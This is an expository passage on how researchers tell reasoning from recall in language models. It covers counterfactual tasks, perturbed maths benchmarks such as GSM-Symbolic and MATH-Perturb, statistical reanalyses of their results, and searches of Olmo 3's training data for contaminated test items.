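In human experiments on problems that share a structure but not a story, such as the garden and marching-band problems, students learn one problem before trying the other. A comparison of ordinary and disguised Blocksworld measures how much a solver depends on familiar names, without first teaching it one of the versions.

One test by Valmeekam and colleagues was closer to the human design. They gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back into the ordinary ones, but it solved only 10 per cent of the problems. It had solved about 35 per cent of the ordinary versions, so translating the names should have let it do much better. By comparison, half of the students who learned which numbers corresponded in the marching-band problem fully transferred the method.

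People also reason worse when the content is abstract or hard to believe. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and many people accept the argument because they believe the conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that believability biased both people and models when they judged such arguments.

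The same study used the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. The rule might be abstract, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", or realistic, such as "everyone drinking beer is over 18". Both versions require the solver to look for possible violations in the same way, but people and models both did better with realistic content. Content had only a modest effect on simpler inferences.

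These results show that people who can reason also have gaps, so a gap is weaker evidence that a model lacks general ability. The causes may still differ between people and models. Wu and colleagues hypothesized that people would do worse under changed rules if they had to hurry, but not necessarily if they had ample time, though they did not test this.

### Changing only how familiar the content is

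Changing the rules of a task can also change its difficulty. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by keeping the structure of the questions and evidence and making only the content unfamiliar. Researchers had already done something similar by changing names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and *MemoReason* applies the method to longer documents.

The researchers took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. They followed rules to keep the new versions coherent. If an article mentioned 14 casualties, for example, the new numbers of injured and dead still had to add up to the new total. They also kept events in the same order and new numbers fairly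 close to the old ones.

Models also did worse on fictitious material in an earlier benchmark, CofCa, but its factual and fictitious sets used different documents and questions. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones, whether or not the content is familiar. If 70 per cent of the factual questions are easy but only 40 per cent of the fictitious ones are, the model will score 78 per cent on the factual set and 66 per cent on the fictitious set. The 12-percentage-point gap would come entirely from the choice of questions.

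MemoReason compares each question with its own fictitious versions. The difference for question i is

Δᵢ = average accuracy on its ten fictitious versions − accuracy on the factual version

and the overall effect is the average of these differences. Because questions about the same document are not independent, the researchers resampled whole documents to calculate confidence intervals.

Nine models answered questions that required arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inferences, with and without some details replaced. When the correct answer depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points in all nine models. On all questions together, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent, but its error rate rose by nearly 80 per cent.

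Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models wrongly gave the familiar answer, as when a model answers 89 to a problem in base 9. A model that ignored the fictitious document and recalled the real facts should give the answer to the factual version. Familiar content clearly helped the models, but only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of their wrong answers to these reasoning questions about fictitious documents matched the factual version.

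This doesn't show how the models reached their correct answers to the factual questions. Recall and careful reading lead to the same answer on those questions, so a model could have recalled many of the answers and still have relied on the document when it contained something new.

The effect was not always specific to reasoning. On questions that only required the model to find a stated fact, GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points when the answer changed, almost as much as the 8.0 points it lost on reasoning questions. Some of the drop may therefore come from difficulty keeping track of invented names, or from losing the chance to confirm a stated fact from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on stated facts and 7.8 on reasoning questions, so unfamiliar content seems to have affected its reasoning as well.

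Training a model to reason at length raised its accuracy but did not close the gap between factual and fictitious questions. A version of OLMo 3 trained this way scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones.

### What can cause a drop

A drop under changed conditions can reflect less practice, a longer computation or interference from the usual answer, and each leaves different traces.

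Lack of practice explains much of the variation in GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy across bases. It scored 60 per cent in base 8 and 74 per cent in base 16, both common in computing, compared with 39 per cent in base 9 and 57 per cent in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88 per cent. The examples would not have helped so much if GPT-4 had been unable to add in an unfamiliar base, though accuracy was still 11 points lower than in base 10.

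Longer computations create more chances for error. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall the melody in its usual key and then convert the note. GPT-4 named 64 per cent of notes correctly in the usual key and 45 per cent in other keys. If GPT-4 did the same as the musician, converting notes correctly 70 per cent of the time would explain the whole difference.

The same reasoning weakens one of Wu and colleagues' arguments for memorization. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98 to 83 per cent in base 10, but from 39 to 15 per cent in base 9. They saw the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorized sums, but a lower error rate per column is enough to explain it. If errors in each column are independent, doubling the number of columns should roughly square the accuracy. Squaring 0.39 gives 0.15, the accuracy observed in base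 9. Squaring 0.98 gives 0.96, so accuracy in base 10 fell further than this model predicts.

Even in base 10, stronger models make mistakes when the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of their errors came from misaligning digits or mishandling borderline carries, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong independently with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 35 per cent for ten carries at p = 0.1. Because these errors occur under the most familiar rules, failures on long base-9 sums are not by themselves evidence that a model relies on recall.

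Interference is easier to detect, because the errors follow the old rule or accuracy falls below chance. When Wu and colleagues rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 located all the objects in a room correctly only 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random answers. It also drew a house and a penguin upright when the prompt asked for them upside down.

MemoReason contains another sign of interference. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of a document's details with fictitious ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Unfamiliarity alone should have made the fully fictitious documents the hardest. Mixing real and invented details seems to cause extra trouble because the invented ones contradict what the model has learned about things it still recognises.

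### When accuracy stays well above chance

A gap between two scores doesn't measure the share of answers that a model recites. GPT-4 scored 98 per cent on addition in base 10 and 74 per cent in base 16. If it had a general procedure for addition, that procedure should have worked at least as well in base 10, which is more familiar. On that assumption, at most 24 percentage points of its base-10 score depended on something that worked only in base 10. The true figure could be much lower, since some of the gap may come from lack of practice in base 16 or the extra steps it requires.

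The remaining 74 points show what GPT-4 could do without relying on base-10 answers, but not how it solved the base-10 problems. It might have recalled 27 + 62 = 89 even though it could have worked it out. Wu and colleagues therefore described reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

How much a score shows also depends on how often guessing would succeed. GPT-4's 54 per cent on the altered chess openings is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between "legal" and "illegal", so it is almost no evidence of a general skill. Its lower score of 39 per cent in base 9 is much stronger evidence, because a guess would almost never be right and a base-10 answer would always be wrong.

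Success in another base doesn't prove transfer from base 10, because training data also include work in other bases. GPT-4, for example, may have learned base 16 directly from programming texts. An experimenter could test transfer more directly by inventing a carrying rule that is unlikely to appear in any text, then comparing how well it is applied by models that differ only in how much ordinary addition they were trained on.

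## Benchmark problems with small changes

Unlike counterfactual tasks, which replace the usual rules with strange ones, perturbations keep the rules and change only some detail of an existing test problem. Many perturbation studies start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Because GSM8K is public and popular, models may have been trained on its problems and answers.

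In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The table shows the main kinds of change applied to this problem, and its last row gives a new problem of the same type.

| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Maria writes the letters | 624 |
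| New numbers | The letters have 5 pages and go to 3 friends | 1,560 |
| Irrelevant clause | One of the friends lives abroad | 624 |
| Reordered premises | The number of friends comes before the length of the letters | 624 |
| Altered condition | James writes 12 pages in the first week and one page more each week than in the week before | 1,950 |
| Newly written problem | Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each. At what price must Lee sell them to make $24? | $44 |

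A model that has stored "624" can get three of these rows right by outputting it. With new numbers, 624 is wrong, but the same multiplication still works. When the condition is altered, the multiplication fails too, because the solver has to add the numbers from 12 to 63, for example by grouping them into 26 pairs that each add up to 75.

### New problems matched to old ones

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote another of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. They then removed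 problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

Lower scores on the new set are evidence of recall only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both sets, but models that old solve few such problems, so any gap between their scores would be small.

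Among the other models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. With test sets this large, two scores near 90 per cent usually differ by less than 2.5 points by chance, so chance is a poor explanation for the largest gaps. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had memorized part of it.

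Even so, answer recall explains only a small part of the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, and a model that could only recite answers would have solved almost none. A model with no gap may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large had no gap, although Mistral's smaller models did. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had removed test problems only from its largest model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even when its training data included some of the answers.

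### New names and numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow, and no new problem matches an old one exactly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template keeps the story and the solution steps but replaces the names and numbers with variables, under conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them. They also made some versions with extra clauses that add steps and others with an irrelevant clause. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models, averaged over the new sets.

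| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41% | 9% | 11% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers. Changing only the names had little effect on average, but changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Accuracy also varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were trying to replicate solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally. They also suggested contamination as a possible cause of the drops.

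The extra clauses make the problem longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second adds a 25 per cent discount on bills above $10, which reduces it to $18. More steps mean more chances to make mistakes, so the drop in Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 79 to 42 per cent is weak evidence of recall. The accuracy of o1-preview hardly changed.

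### How large a drop has to be

A model that can solve 90 per cent of all problems of some type will not score exactly 90 on every set of 100. If its results on different problems are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such sets would give a score between 84 and 96. Between two independent sets of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a drop of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 new problems, which makes the new average more precise, but the original score still rests on only 100 answers. The 3-point drop of o1-preview is within the range of chance.

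Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores with this uncertainty in mind. Tested individually, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are also doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. The published table gives the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the new problems as their fine-tuned versions, down to the standard deviation, although their scores on the original problems differ.

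Overall, the models still tended to do worse on the new problems. Ivanova and colleagues chose one model from each of seven groups, so that closely related models would not count as separate evidence, and found a drop that would be only marginally significant by the usual standard. They regarded this as weak evidence of a real decline, which could have several causes.

Chance alone could also explain the variation between sets. If Llama 3 8B Instruct had a 75 per cent chance of solving every problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The observed standard deviation was smaller, at 2.9 points, because every set uses the same 100 templates, and some are easy and others hard. For example, a model that always solves 50 of the templates and solves each of the others half the time also averages 75 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

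Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that, in their view of reasoning, someone who has understood a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so the results should hardly vary. They acknowledged that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument is reasonable for new names, and they found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved. The argument is weaker for new numbers, since a solver that understands the problem can still make arithmetic mistakes.

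### Separating the change from the difficulty of each problem

A better analysis uses the result on every problem and allows for the fact that some templates are harder than others. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the GSM-Symbolic tests on 20 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, they fitted what statisticians call a mixed model:

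logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × changed + item effect

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but logits have no limits, so the effects can be added. b0 sets the chance of success on an original problem of average difficulty. "Changed" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so b1 measures how much the change helps or hurts. Each template has its own item effect, positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones, which the original problem and its 50 new versions share. Without this term, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

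Suppose b0 is 2.2 and b1 is −0.5. On a problem of average difficulty, the change lowers the chance of success from 90 to 85 per cent. On a hard problem with an item effect of −2.2, it lowers the chance from 50 to 38 per cent. The same b1 produces a drop of 5 percentage points on one problem and 12 on the other, so raw drops are hard to compare between models or between problems of different difficulty.

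Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling templates, rather than individual problems, 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the eight are probably not all false positives.

The numbers in the new problems were also larger. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this and used separate tests of addition to estimate its effect on Phi-3.5 mini. They expected the model to get all three of the problem's calculations right 82 per cent of the time with the larger numbers, compared with 87 per cent for numbers closer to the original. That 5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's 6-point drop across all the templates, though this template may not be typical.

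To test this across the whole benchmark, Długosz and colleagues added a term for the size of the numbers, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a problem. For the 3 and 2 in James's problem, the sum is 0.78. For 30 and 20 it would be 2.78, because multiplying a number by 10 adds 1 to its logarithm. With this term included, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For those four, the results give no clear evidence that anything other than larger numbers caused the drop. Larger numbers may not explain all of it, though, because an effect can also lose significance by becoming harder to estimate.

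Arithmetic errors cannot explain every drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the extra errors would lower the model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but it fell by 8. In the re-evaluation, larger numbers did not explain this model's drop either.

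Długosz and colleagues then changed how the models had to answer. When Phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, its drop was no longer significant, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma 2B's drop was no longer significant when it had to list the given quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma 2 9B and the mathematical model Mathstral had a significant drop only with the original prompt. The only explanation the researchers found for these two drops was patterns learned in training, though they could not rule out extreme sensitivity to the format. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

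### Clauses that should make no difference

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from irrelevant clauses, and the statistics for these drops are not disputed. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview had to add up a bill at today's prices and was also told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. It took 10 per cent off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

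Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to turn such phrases into operations because similar phrases in training had required those operations. If so, the models would be recalling a method rather than an answer. But a solver might also assume that a school problem mentions the small kiwis because they affect the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this second explanation. The original clauses were not public, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones for GSM-Symbolic problems. On the resulting 945 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was irrelevant. Most clauses failed this check, including a remark that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the 117 problems that remained, accuracy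 fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop for stronger models, including one from the original study. However, with 117 problems and accuracy around 95 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could go undetected. The filter may also have removed the most tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. Using a second model's judgements gave a set three times as large, and accuracy again did not drop significantly.

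Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the smaller models' results. Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight solved problems with irrelevant clauses in the prompt, which showed that such clauses should be ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

### When the old method no longer works

A model can pass every test that only changes a problem's numbers by storing a method for each type of problem and never checking whether it applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing the answer in both and making as few edits as possible. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version requires a different one. The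 researchers tested 18 models without tools.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21% | 8% | 6% |

Simple changes reduce most models' accuracy only slightly, but MetaMath 13B is an exception. The MATH benchmark has a training set, which developers may use freely, and a test set. After a simple change, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32 to 7 per cent on problems from the training set but rose from 5 to 8 per cent on problems from the test set. Since the drop occurs only on problems the model had probably trained on, recall of the originals is a much better explanation than a general difficulty with new numbers.

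All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions. The drop alone is ambiguous because the hard versions also require more difficult methods, so Huang and colleagues examined the wrong answers. One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible speaking orders work for each of those 10 groups, so the answer is 1/36.

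Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In 30 per cent of its failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. Another hard version asks for only the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, while the original asks for all of them. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini listed two solutions instead of only the smaller one.

From 20 errors per model, the researchers estimated that recall of this kind caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Because the samples are small, the margins of error are wide, at about 19 to 64 per cent for o1-mini and 9 to 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attributing an error to recall is also partly subjective, since a model might list too many solutions through carelessness. Models recalled the original answer outright less often. For most models, fewer than 10 per cent of the wrong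 answers to hard versions matched the original problem's answer, and the models almost never repeated their earlier solutions word for word.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, much as Gick and Holyoak gave students the fortress story. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected 24 to 40 per cent of the large commercial models' errors, but it also made them fail problems they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 points. A source that looks almost identical to the target can mislead a solver when the source's method no longer applies.

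### Changes of different kinds and strengths

The studies so far used different problems and models, so their drops are hard to compare. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, made several kinds of change to the same problems. They translated each problem into a short program, changed the program, ran it to get the new answer, and had a language model put the change back into words. They distinguish three levels:

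- *Observe* is the original problem.
- *Mutate* replaces a number or adds irrelevant information, while the steps that lead to the answer stay the same.
- *Imagine* leaves the original text in place and appends a statement that revises it.

In the problem about James's letters, a second-level change would replace "2 friends" with "3 friends". A third-level change would keep the two friends but add "Suppose James writes to 3 friends instead" at the end. The answer is 936 in both cases, but at the third level the solver must also override an earlier statement.

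On GSM8K, most models solved about 95 per cent of the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy by around 10 points for nearly all of them, and adding irrelevant information lowered it less, especially for larger models. Accuracy was lowest at the third level. Models did worse on third-level problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, so longer solutions do not explain this. But this comparison does not account for the size of the numbers, which affected accuracy in GSM-Symbolic. About 3 per cent of the problems with new numbers and 5 to 7 per cent of those at the third level were faulty, which accounts for part of the drop.

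Models also seem to do worse when the form of the question is unfamiliar. Most did better on the changed problems when the prompt contained solved examples of both original and changed problems. A model may therefore fail at the third level because it has not understood how to treat the added sentence, which a comprehension check could reveal.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, produced 4,473 new versions of the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic, varying the strength of the changes in five steps. Six kinds of change keep the numbers and the answer: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer background text and conflicting instructions. For each kind, Golsefid recorded the first step at which a model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the original problems.

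The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell that far only under the most forceful conflicting instructions. GPT-4o mini fell that far at the first step with irrelevant sentences and at the third with longer background text. Testing at a single strength would not have revealed these differences. However, steady accuracy under these changes is not evidence against answer recall, because the stored answer remains correct at every step.

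Golsefid cites earlier work in which reordering independent premises lowered accuracy on deductive problems by more than 30 per cent. Such a drop shows that a model depends on the usual order, but a new order can also make a problem harder by separating facts that the solver needs to use together.

A seventh group of problems had no answer, and the correct response was to say so. The four models did this 92 to 95 per cent of the time when essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them did it only 7 or 8 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number, applying a familiar method where it made no sense. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, but the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt.

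### Puzzles of growing size

A 2025 dispute was about puzzles whose rules stay the same as their size increases. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which require 127 or 255 moves.

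One objection was that the models had to write out every move and could reach their output limit before finishing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct, and the models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens. Another puzzle in the dispute, about pairs of people crossing a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so it is a mistake to count failure in those cases as a failure of reasoning.

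Output limits do not explain all the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The *Illusion of Thinking* researchers replied that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, well before any limit. But small error rates compound here, as they do in long sums. A solver that knows the method and makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would complete all 255 moves in 8 per cent of attempts. The correct programs are not evidence of transfer, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and a model can recall the program.

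### Which changes test which kind of recall

The value of a change depends on whether a stored answer or a stored method would still succeed.

| Change | Stored answer | Stored method | Other causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, wording or order | Right | Works | Unfamiliar wording |
| Irrelevant clause | Right | Works if the solver ignores the clause | Ambiguity |
| New numbers | Wrong | Works | Larger numbers |
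| Newly written, matched problem | None | Often works | Unequal difficulty |
| Condition that requires another method | Wrong | Fails | A harder method |
| More steps or a larger puzzle | Wrong | Works, with more chances to slip | Output limits |

Changing the numbers in a problem or writing new problems tests whether a model is recalling answers, if the new versions are no harder than the originals. Altering a problem's conditions tests whether the model is recalling a method, but researchers also have to examine the errors, because a lower score may only reflect a harder problem. Adding steps or enlarging a puzzle mainly makes it more difficult.

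As with the answer 89 in base 9, a wrong answer is most informative when only one explanation predicts it. If James writes 12 pages in the first week and one more each week, a model that ignores the increase answers 12 × 52 = 624. That is also the answer to the original problem, so the model could have either reused the old method or recalled the stored answer. If James starts with 30 pages instead, the correct answer is 2,886, the old method gives 1,560, and the stored answer is still 624. An answer of 2,876 would match neither the old method nor the stored answer, and would more likely be a slip in the addition.

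## Searching and controlling the training data

In the tests described so far, researchers infer what a model has stored from how well it solves a changed version of a problem. When the training data are public, they can also search the data for the original problem. Most leading developers keep their data secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, whose developers released the training data along with the weights.

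### Searching for copies

The simplest search looks for exact phrases. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Olmo models, finds training documents that share such phrases with a model's response. A phrase search for the sum from 1 to 100 would find the textbook page but miss the version about a pile of logs. It can also find documents that share only a style with the response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on answers to moral questions and found that a relatively large share of the matches came from later stages of training. The researchers pointed out that these stages contain many explanations in a similar style, so the model may have acquired its moral knowledge earlier.

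An embedding search compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This search could find the pile of logs, but it might also find a lesson on adding odd numbers, which is a different problem on the same topic. Researchers can then have another language model read each pair and judge whether the problems are the same. That model makes mistakes, and it can't catch copies that the embedding search missed.

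In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, asked questions about them, and tested whether different search methods could identify the article that supported each answer. A method that added information from inside the model did better than the best text search in most of their comparisons, so similarity between texts is not always enough to identify where an answer came from.

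### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used an embedding search and a judge to look for semantic duplicates of test items in training data. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if it poses the same problem in different words, poses a more general problem, or supplies the key idea. In one example, the test problem was to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3], and the training data contained a function that did the same thing with different code.

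They searched a random 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. For the two programming benchmarks, a Gemini model judged up to 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets, and a stronger Gemini model checked the pairs the first model had flagged.

| Benchmark | Kind of problem | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
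| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming | Semantic duplicates of 76% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of problems |
| MuSR | Stories such as murder mysteries | No duplicates |

The Olmo team has since corrected the ZebraLogic error. Developers usually try to remove test problems from the data before training, mostly by looking for shared strings of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to the semantic duplicates they had found. Together, the filters removed only 11 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP pairs.

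Measured against human labels, the judge missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of unrelated pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds, but that conclusion depends on the second check, because at a 5.5 per cent error rate, with independent errors, the first judge would accept at least one of 100 unrelated pairs 99.7 per cent of the time. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40 per cent of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

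Finding no copy is also weak evidence that the data contains none when the search covers only a sample. A 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of including a document that occurs once in the data, and a 63 per cent chance of including at least one copy of a document that occurs 100 times. So MuSR problems could still be in the rest of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Finding a copy of a problem in the training data doesn't prove that the model used it. The model might have solved the problem without the copy, as Mistral Large may have done with GSM8K. Comparing accuracy on problems with and without copies doesn't prove it either, because the problems with copies may be easier. On CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. A better test is to add copies to the training data and measure how accuracy changes.

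### Adding copies on purpose

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. The researchers also tested each model on a control benchmark to see whether any gain extended to related problems. The controls were detective puzzles for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval, another set of Python problems, for MBPP. Ranges in the table cover different ways of rewriting the problems.

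| Benchmark and training material | Half with copies in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 37% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
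| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by almost the same amount on both halves. The fine-tuning data contained copies of only one half, so recall of answers learned in fine-tuning can't explain the gain on the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, a gain that extends to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. It is a form of near transfer.

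The flat control score is only weak evidence that the gain did not extend to the detective puzzles. The model scored 28 per cent on them, and guessing gives about 24 per cent, so the puzzles may have been too hard for a modest improvement to show.

The researchers also fine-tuned on the training items closest to MuSR problems, excluding duplicates, to check whether similar topics alone could produce the gain. Accuracy hardly changed, but even these items were not very similar to MuSR problems, with a highest cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The model could still have gained by learning MuSR's format or Claude's way of solving such problems.

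On MBPP, exact copies mainly improved scores on the half that the model had trained on, as one would expect from recall. Semantic duplicates improved scores on both halves and raised the score on HumanEval, the control, from 55 to 67 per cent. Calculated from the published standard errors, the HumanEval gain is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the gain on the half of MBPP that the model had not trained on is about 1.5 times. The evidence for transfer to HumanEval is therefore stronger than the evidence for transfer within MBPP.

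Results on ZebraLogic are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of its puzzles. Exact copies raised accuracy somewhat, while semantic duplicates made little difference or lowered it.

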